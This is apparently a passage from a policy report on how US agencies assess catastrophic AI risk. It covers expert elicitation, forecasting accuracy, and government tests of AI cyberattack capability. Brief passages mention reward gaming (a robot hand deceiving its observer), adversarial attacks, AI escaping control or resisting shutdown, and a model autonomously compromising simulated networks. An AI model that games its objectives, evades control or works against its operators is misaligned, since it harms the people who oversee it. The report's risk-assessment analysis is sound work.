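Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not basing the study on probabilities. The first is that there is too little evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists do not fully understand how extreme climate change would unfold. Structured surveys of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but Willis and colleagues think they would probably be inadequate for risks that are very new or poorly understood. They would have low confidence in any probability for such a risk, whatever its source.

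The other reason the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment gives for not ranking the six risks is that they are too different to compare on one scale. Astronomers can calculate asteroids' orbits, while nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders have not yet made. According to the assessment, ranking the two risks together by probability times consequence would hide more than it showed.

The shortage of evidence is a good legal defence for not estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, since the Act requires estimates of individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". It is less convincing as a general rule, because Willis and colleagues do not apply it consistently. They have low confidence in their estimate of the long-term death toll from a supereruption, yet they publish it with a warning. They could have done the same for AI by giving a very wide range and stating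 plainly that it might change. They mention several surveys in which AI researchers gave numerical estimates, but they adopt none of them.

The objection to a single scale does not apply to the Act, because Congress asked for likelihood and consequences separately. DHS can therefore comply without multiplying them or ranking the risks.

Two of the Act's requirements have no exception for weak evidence, and the study meets neither. It doesn't give the total risk for the next 30 years, and it gives only the direction in which the risk from each hazard will change over the next ten years, not a numerical forecast. The study's list of tasks includes the numerical forecast but not the 30-year total, which suggests that DHS and FEMA may not have asked for the total.

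The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment concludes that global catastrophic risk as a whole is likely to increase over the coming decade. If one risk rises and another falls, the direction of the total depends on the rough size of each change. The conclusion is probably safe here, because the only risk that might fall is asteroid impact, which was tiny to begin with. Reaching it still required rough judgements of likelihood.

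The assessment is unclear about whether the risk from AI is increasing. The table of trends in the final chapter lists it as increasing, but according to the accompanying text, the uncertainties make any change difficult to determine with confidence.

### Five routes from AI to catastrophe

Willis and colleagues treat AI differently from the other five hazards because it has no physical force of its own. An asteroid destroys a city by hitting it. AI does its damage through something else, such as a weapon, a power grid or a person who believes what it reports. The study compares it to petrol on a fire, and identifies five ways in which it could make things worse:

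- *Help for malicious users.* AI can give more people access to specialised knowledge. This matters most if knowledge is the main thing holding an attacker back, and the authors stress that anyone planning a chemical or biological attack would still need physical tools.
- *Specification failure.* Developers give a system a goal that is only close to what they want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked the same.
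- *Robustness failure.* A system works well in familiar conditions and badly elsewhere. Some facial-analysis programs got up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women wrong, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, after training on data in which lighter-skinned people made up over 80 per cent.
- *Adversarial attack.* Somebody tampers with the data a system learns from or the input it receives. Researchers have hidden a stop sign from a self-driving car's vision system by putting stickers on it.
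- *Errors that are hard to find and fix.* Even developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and retraining it may conceal a fault instead of removing it.

The last item makes the other four worse and is not really a separate cause. The list is still more useful than DHS's original topics, which covered only misuse, because it includes specification and robustness failures, which can happen when nobody intends harm.

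None of these examples is close to catastrophic. A fault like the misplaced robot hand could cause a global disaster only if it occurred in a system that controls something important and people missed it or couldn't stop it. Willis and colleagues consider this possibility for nuclear weapons, pandemics, the environment, and the systems that run society. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a single day. A similar fault in AI that many banks relied on could do far more damage. How much would depend largely on how closely the banks were connected, so the structure of the financial system matters as much as the quality of the AI.

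### What the study makes of weak evidence

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. It finds inadequate evidence to suggest that AI's effects on other dangers would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. It is more dismissive of the idea that AI systems could escape human control and leave people powerless. It sees "no compelling evidence" that this could happen in the same period and describes such scenarios as thought exercises.

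These statements are easy to misread as reassurance. A lack of evidence that an event will happen is not evidence against it, and if its likelihood is deeply uncertain, a high probability is as hard to rule out as a low one.

The support for the 30-year judgement is also thin. The assessment cites two works, one about whether AI could be conscious and the other about whether sudden jumps in AI's abilities are an illusion created by how researchers measure them. Neither settles the matter, because a system would not need to be conscious to resist being switched off, and one that improved gradually could become just as capable as one that improved in jumps.

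The evidence was old by the time the assessment appeared. The main search ended in September 2023, six months after the release of GPT-4, although the AI chapter cites a few later works. The assessment describes existing systems as narrow, with outputs relevant to one kind of mental task. Gerstein and Leidy made the same mistake in their study of infrastructure, but it matters more here. A narrow program that fails at its one task may be easy to replace, but a general one that can write software and act on its own for hours could cause trouble in ways its owner never considered. A new edition would have to start from general systems like these.

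### Prevention, and a gap where response should be

Each chapter sorts possible remedies into four groups. A government can make the event less likely, interrupt the process that leads from the event to harm, reduce the severity of the harm, or respond and recover afterwards. The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment adapts this scheme from the risk analyst Granger Morgan and illustrates it with a severe solar storm. People could rely less on electricity, shield equipment or shut it down when a warning comes, keep spare transformers, and store food for the repair period.

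Almost all the measures the study lists for AI are meant to prevent a catastrophe. Developers could build safer systems or pause development until they have agreed on safety protocols. Once AI is in use, people could assess its risks in each setting, keep control of important decisions, monitor performance and retain the ability to undo changes. The table of remedies lists no separate measures for reducing the severity of an AI catastrophe and marks response and recovery "not applicable".

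Willis and colleagues say that AI could cause a catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover is impractical, if not infeasible. They have a point about the most extreme cases. If an AI system had taken control of factories and communications and was resisting attempts to stop it, a conventional recovery plan might be worthless. Nobody can rehearse a response without first describing the event.

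Most of the AI chapter in the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment covers dangers that people can describe. If AI matters mainly because it makes pandemics, nuclear war and infrastructure failures more likely, then the responses to those disasters are also responses to AI. The assessment's table of remedies includes faster development of medical treatments for a pandemic, and stocks of food and medicine for a nuclear war. A patient infected with an AI-designed virus would still need a hospital bed. Where the cause does matter, a government needs an additional plan, for example to remove malicious software that is still in the power network.

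There is no obvious legal obstacle to FEMA coordinating the federal response to an AI crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security may ask FEMA to coordinate the federal response to incidents outside the Stafford Act, the main American disaster relief law. Such incidents could include an AI crisis that did not fit the legal definition of a disaster.

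"Largely unknown" would have been more accurate than "not applicable". Reading that response does not apply gives an emergency manager a reason to leave AI to somebody else, whereas learning that research is missing may lead them to ask for some. The study gives better advice elsewhere, where it recommends scenarios, games and exercises for risks with irreducible uncertainty, including AI. In RAND's later crisis exercises, players readily listed things they would want during an AI emergency, such as a way to find and isolate infected systems.

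### Matching the strategy to the evidence

The final chapter plots the risks on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how far the consequences would reach, from one region on the left to the whole world on the right. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, with the weakest evidence at the top.

The lower left has hazards that scientists understand well and that would damage one region, such as small asteroids and the local effects of a volcanic eruption. Willis and colleagues think the government can handle these with its existing planning system. FEMA could check, for instance, whether its evacuation plans would work for an asteroid strike on a city.

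The evidence on natural pandemics, large asteroids and the worldwide effects of a supereruption is fairly good, but no country could manage the consequences alone. The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment therefore recommends plans that rely on international cooperation.

The evidence on engineered pandemics and AI that pursues its own goals is weak, and the consequences would be global. Because no forecast of these risks is reliable, the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment advises against looking for the single best plan. It favors measures that work tolerably well across many different futures, and plans that a government can revise as it learns more. It also calls for more federal research and closer contact between countries.

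The chart has a second entry for AI, covering its effects on existing risks. The evidence for this entry is also weak, but its reach must depend on which risk AI affects. An AI failure in one country's power grid and an AI-related nuclear war could hardly belong in the same place on the chart.

The chart helps explain why "gather more data" and "write a plan" can each be good advice for some risks and bad for others. It is less useful for deciding what to fund, because it sorts risks rather than the measures a government could pay for. Early detection of disease, for example, would help with both natural and engineered pandemics, which are far apart on the vertical axis. To address this, Willis and colleagues recommend a portfolio of measures, including some that help against many risks, such as civil defence, and some that help against only one, such as deflecting an asteroid. They do not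 estimate how much these measures would cost or how much risk they would remove.

The chart also omits pandemics caused by laboratory leaks, although it includes natural and intentional pandemics and the study discusses leaks elsewhere. The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment notes that the chart shows only examples, but a regulator could act on the omitted case without knowing anything about terrorists.

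### Reception, and the report that Congress required

The assessment has drawn little published criticism, and the most detailed public comment was favourable. In his November 2024 article *Global Existential Risks*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke called the assessment well done. He welcomed its finding that climate change poses serious risks but is not an existential threat. He also thought it benefited from being produced at a research centre, away from political appointees.

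Pielke suggested publishing a new edition every year or two, though the Act requires one only every ten years, and covering more hazards. In an earlier paper he had warned about financial meltdowns, supply chain failures and massive solar storms. Solar storms would have been easy to add, since Willis and colleagues had already used one to explain their method. The Act itself asks for a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones, and six chapters do not provide one.

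DHS could update the chapter on AI more often than the other five rather than revise all six every year, and nothing in the Act prevents this.

The DHS Science and Technology Directorate sponsored the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, but the report carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. Pielke's description of it as the government's own assessment is therefore not quite right. The report was written in the expectation that it would inform FEMA's response to the Act, so a separate response was evidently still expected.

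Section 823 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send a report to two Senate committees and two House committees. The first was due in December 2023, ten months before RAND released the study. No such report appears to be public. DHS may have sent one privately, since the section does not require publication, or it may have forwarded HSOAC's study and considered the requirement met. In the second case, Congress would still lack the 30-year total and the numerical forecast it asked for.

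## Asking experts for probabilities

The 2024 assessment gives no probability for an AI catastrophe, because Willis and colleagues would have had little confidence in any figure. An agency that wanted one would have to rely on people's judgement, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting such judgements from specialists. It can draw out what they know and show how far they disagree, but it can't supply missing evidence.

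### From a question to a set of answers

The choice of experts can change the result substantially. People often study a risk because it worries them, so specialists in AI disasters will probably give higher estimates than computer scientists in general. The specialists also know more about the subject, so it is hard to say which group's estimate is biased.

A usable question for experts specifies an event, a threshold, a deadline and the policies they should assume. For example, a survey could ask, "If current safety rules stay in place, what is the probability that an attack planned with the help of AI kills at least 10,000 people before 2032?" By contrast, "Could AI cause a disaster soon?" is too vague for anyone to check the answer later.

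Many panels then follow some version of the *Delphi method*, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Its core principles, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified form called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

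1. Each expert studies the same background material, makes a private estimate and writes down the reasons for it.
2. The organisers collect the estimates, and the group discusses the points on which it disagrees.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence.

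Experts give their first estimates privately so that nobody just follows the most senior person in the room. The discussion can then clear up misunderstandings, such as one expert counting only deaths while another also counts financial losses. But the answers may also move closer together because people dislike disagreeing with the group, so a narrower range after three rounds does not prove that the panel's estimates have become more accurate.

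### Three experts and three averages

Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years at 0.1, 1 and 30 per cent. The catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and the government could buy a safety programme that would halve the chance of it happening. The programme's value depends on how the organisers combine the three estimates.

| Method | Combined probability | Value of halving the risk |
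|---|---|---|
| Mean (add the three and divide by three) | 10.4% | $5.2 billion |
| Median (the middle answer) | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| Geometric mean (multiply the three and take the cube root) | 1.4% | $0.7 billion |

A $2 billion programme would be well worth its cost if judged by the mean, but not by the geometric mean or the median. A $600 million programme would be worth its cost by the geometric mean but not by the median.

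The mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right and the government wants to know its expected loss. However, nearly all of the mean comes from the most worried expert's answer. If that answer rose from 30 to 60 per cent, the mean would almost double and the median would not change. Using the median prevents one wild answer from distorting the result, but it would also exclude a warning from the one expert who had noticed something the others had missed.

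The geometric mean treats a step from 0.1 to 1 per cent as equal to a step from 1 to 10, which suits estimates that differ by factors of ten. Its weakness is that it is sensitive to very low estimates. If the expert with the lowest estimate had said 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, the geometric mean would fall to 0.3 per cent, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

Organisers can also give some experts more weight. In a method Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and each expert is then weighted by performance. If the three experts earned weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the weighted mean would be about 3.4 per cent. This works best when the test questions resemble the real one. Organisers can test volcanologists on past eruptions, but they have no past AI catastrophes to ask about.

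Averaging experts' estimates doesn't show why one expert said 30 per cent and another said 0.1 per cent. They may disagree about whether a current AI model can do a particular task. If so, the government could test the model, which would be more useful than any method of averaging.

### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise of this kind, a Delphi study carried out in three rounds between September and November 2025. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed every round. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who stated their employer, only 12 worked for a government.

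The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers.

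They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately left these efforts vague.

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21 per cent) and the centralisation of power (18 per cent). With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and none fell below 5 per cent.

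Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, not about the danger itself. If the experts shared the same mistake, surveying more of them would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. Because the averages are means, a minority who gave high probabilities could account for much of a figure such as 21.5 per cent, as in the example of three experts.

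Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one. Some of the risks also overlap. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

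### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study's most important detail is its definition of "catastrophic", which covered any outcome that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. An outcome could also qualify under any of eight other kinds of harm, with thresholds such as a "total surveillance state" or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

These thresholds are far from equal. If a government values each death prevented at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. American law treats a disaster of that size as a catastrophic incident, but such a disaster hardly sets back human civilization at the global scale.

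When a question asks for the chance of any one of several outcomes, the answer must be at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. An expert who saw a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths and a 12 per cent chance of a $100 billion loss would have to answer at least 12 per cent. Readers cannot tell from the published figure which outcome the expert had in mind. The other outcomes may explain why false information, which is unlikely to kill a million people, still scored 12.8 per cent.

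Some experts may have reached the threshold by adding up ordinary losses. One wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, though no single event would look like a catastrophe to an emergency agency.

The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial with six experts because some existing harms, such as cybercrime, cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion was too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

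So the study does not show that experts see a 10 per cent chance of mass death from each of 18 risks. Forecasters in an earlier tournament gave probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for catastrophes by 2030, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths. The two sets of estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred even if both groups agreed about the risks.

The order of the risks is more useful than the percentages, because the experts rated every risk on the same odd scale. Even the order depends partly on which experts rated which risks. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, and 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but only twentieth by severity. An agency could reasonably conclude that weapons and cyberattacks belong near the top of its own list,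 but it could not use the 21 per cent figure in a budget calculation.

### RAND's panel on what to do

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work, but a smaller Delphi study from RAND came closer to doing so. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

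The experts were unenthusiastic about most of them, and by the third round they had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They thought the two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They gave the worst ratings to mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

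This does not necessarily conflict with the larger study, whose experts gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. A government can be responsible for a problem and still be unlikely to act on it. Romanosky and colleagues combined desirability and feasibility in their overall assessment, so a low rating for mandatory audits does not mean audits would fail if Congress required them.

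Judgements of feasibility also go out of date quickly. The panel gave its answers in January and February 2025, during a change of administration, and RAND published them in March 2026. An official choosing between measures now would need to ask experts again.

### Pricing a story

The questions in both Delphi studies covered broad categories. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose asking about detailed stories instead. (This is Carson Ezell, not the Barry Ezell who defended probabilities for terrorism.) They base their proposal on a terrorism insurance exercise in which the U.S. government describes an imaginary attack to insurers and asks what it would cost them. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind.

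The proposal would turn this into a repeated process:

1. One team writes a detailed account of an AI catastrophe, including points where somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The organisers add these estimates to those for events that have really occurred, and publish the scenario and the new total.
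4. The writers start on another catastrophe.

The expected loss per year is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario once in 1,000 years at a cost of $200 billion, and another once in 200 years at $20 billion. The first adds $200 million a year and the second $100 million, for a total of $300 million. An analyst who counted only past events would estimate zero if neither scenario had ever happened.

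Carpenter and colleagues allow that this analyst might notice some imagined risks anyway. If π is the share noticed, the estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is one-quarter, the analyst in the example would miss $225 million of the $300 million.

However, the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, not against the true risk. If they had overstated both frequencies a hundredfold, the true figure would be $3 million a year, and the analyst who said zero would be much closer to it than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check".

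Their best idea is to separate the writers from the underwriters. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story are poor judges of whether it will happen, and a sceptical underwriter can give it a frequency close to zero. The method could therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. The 2024 assessment includes storylines but has no second step in which underwriters estimate their frequency.

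A detailed scenario helps underwriters estimate the loss but makes the frequency harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb on one particular street corner at eleven in the morning is almost zero, even though the chance of a bomb somewhere in an American city is much higher. Underwriters would have to price a whole group of similar events, and somebody would have to decide which events belong in each group. In the insurance exercise, underwriters avoid this problem because they mainly estimate losses.

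Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because attackers could learn from them and an AI system working against its operators might choose a method that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates. The proposal is so far a mathematical model with illustrations, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

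### Rough numbers or none

Supporters of numerical estimates argue, as in the dispute over terrorism risk, that writing down a number reveals a judgement that would otherwise stay hidden. This can be useful even if the number is inaccurate. Three experts could all call a catastrophe "unlikely" while privately thinking 0.1, 1 and 30 per cent. They would appear to agree, so nobody would ask the third why their estimate was so much higher.

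Critics reply that a number can suggest knowledge that nobody has. Carpenter and colleagues present a strong version of this objection, although they go on to propose a way to produce estimates. They divide deep uncertainty into two kinds. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but not assign probabilities to them. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", people cannot even list all the possible events.

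Some of the most important harms from advanced AI may be harms nobody has described. It is hard to see how an expert could divide 100 per cent among the possible outcomes when some of those outcomes are unknown. Drug regulators rarely have this problem. They may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly how serious it is.

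The objection is strongest against an estimate of total risk, such as the 30-year figure that Congress requested, because the total has to include events nobody has thought of. It is much weaker against an estimate for a well-defined event with a deadline, because an expert can give a probability that a particular kind of attack will kill 10,000 people by 2032 without listing everything else that AI might do.

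The study of 272 experts offers some support to both sides. Its numbers showed how much the experts disagreed about the worst outcomes, which a verbal summary would have hidden. But "18 of 24 risks" means little without the definition of a catastrophe, which is easy to leave out when repeating the figure.

### How accurate have the forecasters been?

This dispute is partly about facts, since researchers can compare old forecasts with what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The organisers scored the forecasts, so they could identify people and methods that did much better than the rest. Forecasters with outstanding records became known as *superforecasters*.

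Forecasters have done less well on AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did.

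Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to ask a panel instead of one adviser. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

A later survey suggests that forecasters do best when they have a trend to follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and worried about catastrophe. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. They did worse on questions closer to homeland security. They expected a score of 62 per cent on a test of hacking skill, but the result was 82. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical,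 biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it.

If one event happens after experts gave it a 30 per cent chance, that proves little about their accuracy, since such events should happen three times in ten. Experts who underestimate what AI can do may not also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on attackers, defences and luck as well. Still, an agency should be wary of a reassuring estimate if it depends on AI remaining unable to do something.

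So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk, so answers to such questions offer little basis for weighting experts' estimates of AI catastrophe.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, although the human forecasts used for the comparison dated from 2024.

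An agency could put the same questions to a panel of AI models every week at little cost, and notice quickly when the answers changed. This would help most with near-term warning signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of which kinds of forecaster do best. For catastrophes, AI forecasts have the same problem as human ones, because forecasts of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent will both look right if nothing happens.

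The 272 experts' estimates are high enough to test. If 18 risks each have at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by September 2030, the expected number of risks with such an outcome is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are correlated. If no such outcome occurred, that would be evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, though weak evidence if the risks tend to occur together. Someone would first have to decide whether scattered losses over five years count as a catastrophe, and what would qualify as a "global loss of privacy". Separate questions about deaths and financial losses would have been much easier to score.

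## Assessing AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts for their greatest concerns about AI, and the experts named weapons and cyberattacks more often than any other risk. Governments can gather evidence on this risk directly by setting an AI model a task and seeing whether it succeeds, but estimating the likelihood of an attack from the result is much harder.

### The 2024 report on weapons of mass destruction

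President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Department of Homeland Security to report on whether AI could help people use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the office consulted the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside organisations that test AI models.

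The office finished the report in late April 2024, about six months after the order, which was quick compared with the department's earlier series on emerging risks. The public did not see it until June, after "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

The office's main finding was that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to make and use chemical and biological weapons. An attacker would still need a laboratory, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), but the office thought that laboratories customers can operate remotely could make this less of an obstacle. It also warned that gaps in American safety rules, combined with AI, could make dangerous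 research accidents more likely.

Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) called this a stark warning, but the findings quoted in the press are hedged. According to them, AI "may create novel risks" and "could increase the likelihood" of harm, but they don't estimate the size of the increase.

The advice was more specific. Among other things, the office wanted the government and developers to:

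- keep some sensitive chemical and biological data out of the public databases on which AI could train;
- check the identity of people who use high-risk tools, such as software for biological design;
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft;
- arrange for outsiders to test models before release, and report hazards found afterwards;
- write standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".

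None of this was binding, and FedScoop found it unclear what the test questions would involve. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the leading developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". One reason, according to the report, was their "inconsistent access" to specialists in chemical and biological threats. This is a good argument for government testing, because intelligence agencies are more likely than developers to know what stopped real plots from succeeding, even though a developer may know its model better than anyone.

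DHS told Nextgov/FCW that the office would build AI into its regular threat and risk assessments. The office had less than two years to do so, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the administration later proposed dismantling the office. Congress agreed to the proposal in the 2026 funding act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

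Congress divided about $375 million of the office's work among seven parts of DHS, with $217 million going to FEMA, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. The department's policy office became responsible for assessing CBRN risks, under a $33 million budget line that also covers planning for detection. Congress told the Secretary to appoint a coordinator and to explain within 90 days how DHS would avoid any "degradation" of the old office's functions.

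In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) thought some transfers made sense, such as moving training to FEMA. But Coyle expected countering weapons of mass destruction to lose influence as an issue, because a civil service coordinator ranks below the assistant secretary who had led the office. The choice of the policy office is also a concern, because Andrew Janca has described a decline in its analytical skills.

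### What a test measures

In the United States, the main government tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements build on earlier partnerships that CAISI has renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

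Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a "capture the flag" challenge, the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

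Those challenges test separate skills, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

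Ten attempts are a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the first nine failures. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

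The test may also have understated what the model can do. AISI limited the computing power for each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. A well-funded attacker could pay for more. Because the test has one bias in each direction, the real danger could be higher or lower than the score indicates.

An evaluation result applies only to the model version tested. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), AISI later reported that the April version had completed it in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI notes that some early evaluations used a weaker internal version.

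Even AISI has struggled to keep up. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first rate means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second almost six times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. An agency's annual risk assessment would have been badly out of date throughout this period.

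### Uplift and the control group

AISI measured what Mythos Preview could do by itself. To find out how much a model would help a person, researchers need to measure *uplift*, the improvement over what that person could do without it. The standard way is a controlled trial:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as science graduates with no specialist training.
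2. They assign each person at random to one of two groups. The control group may use the internet, and the other group may use the internet and the AI model.
3. Everybody attempts the same harmless tasks, which require skills similar to those an attacker would need.
4. Graders who do not know who had the AI score the results, and the researchers compare the groups.

The control group matters because much of what a chatbot tells people is already on the internet, so even a frightening answer may not make them more capable of an attack than an internet search would.

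Small trials can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and 10 per cent of the control group and 16 per cent of the AI group complete the task. The difference is 6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to +19, so the model might have lowered people's success rate or nearly tripled it. A headline that the trial "found no significant uplift" would be accurate but too reassuring. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 2 to 10 points, which excludes zero.

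Researchers must also decide what the control group may use. If it may use last year's AI model, the trial measures only the improvement since then. Five successive models could each raise the success rate by a fifth, which might look tolerable each time, but together they would multiply it by about 2.5. Comparing against a group without AI shows the full change, but this becomes less realistic as AI spreads, because few attackers would now work without it.

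No trial can include a real attack, so volunteers spend a limited time on substitute tasks. A committed group might work for years and learn from its failures. AI could be more useful to that group than to the volunteers, because it could help at every stage, or less useful, because the group would eventually have found the answers anyway.

### From a test score to a national risk

Even a perfect trial would cover only one of the steps between a capable model and a successful attack, and the data on most of the other steps are worse.

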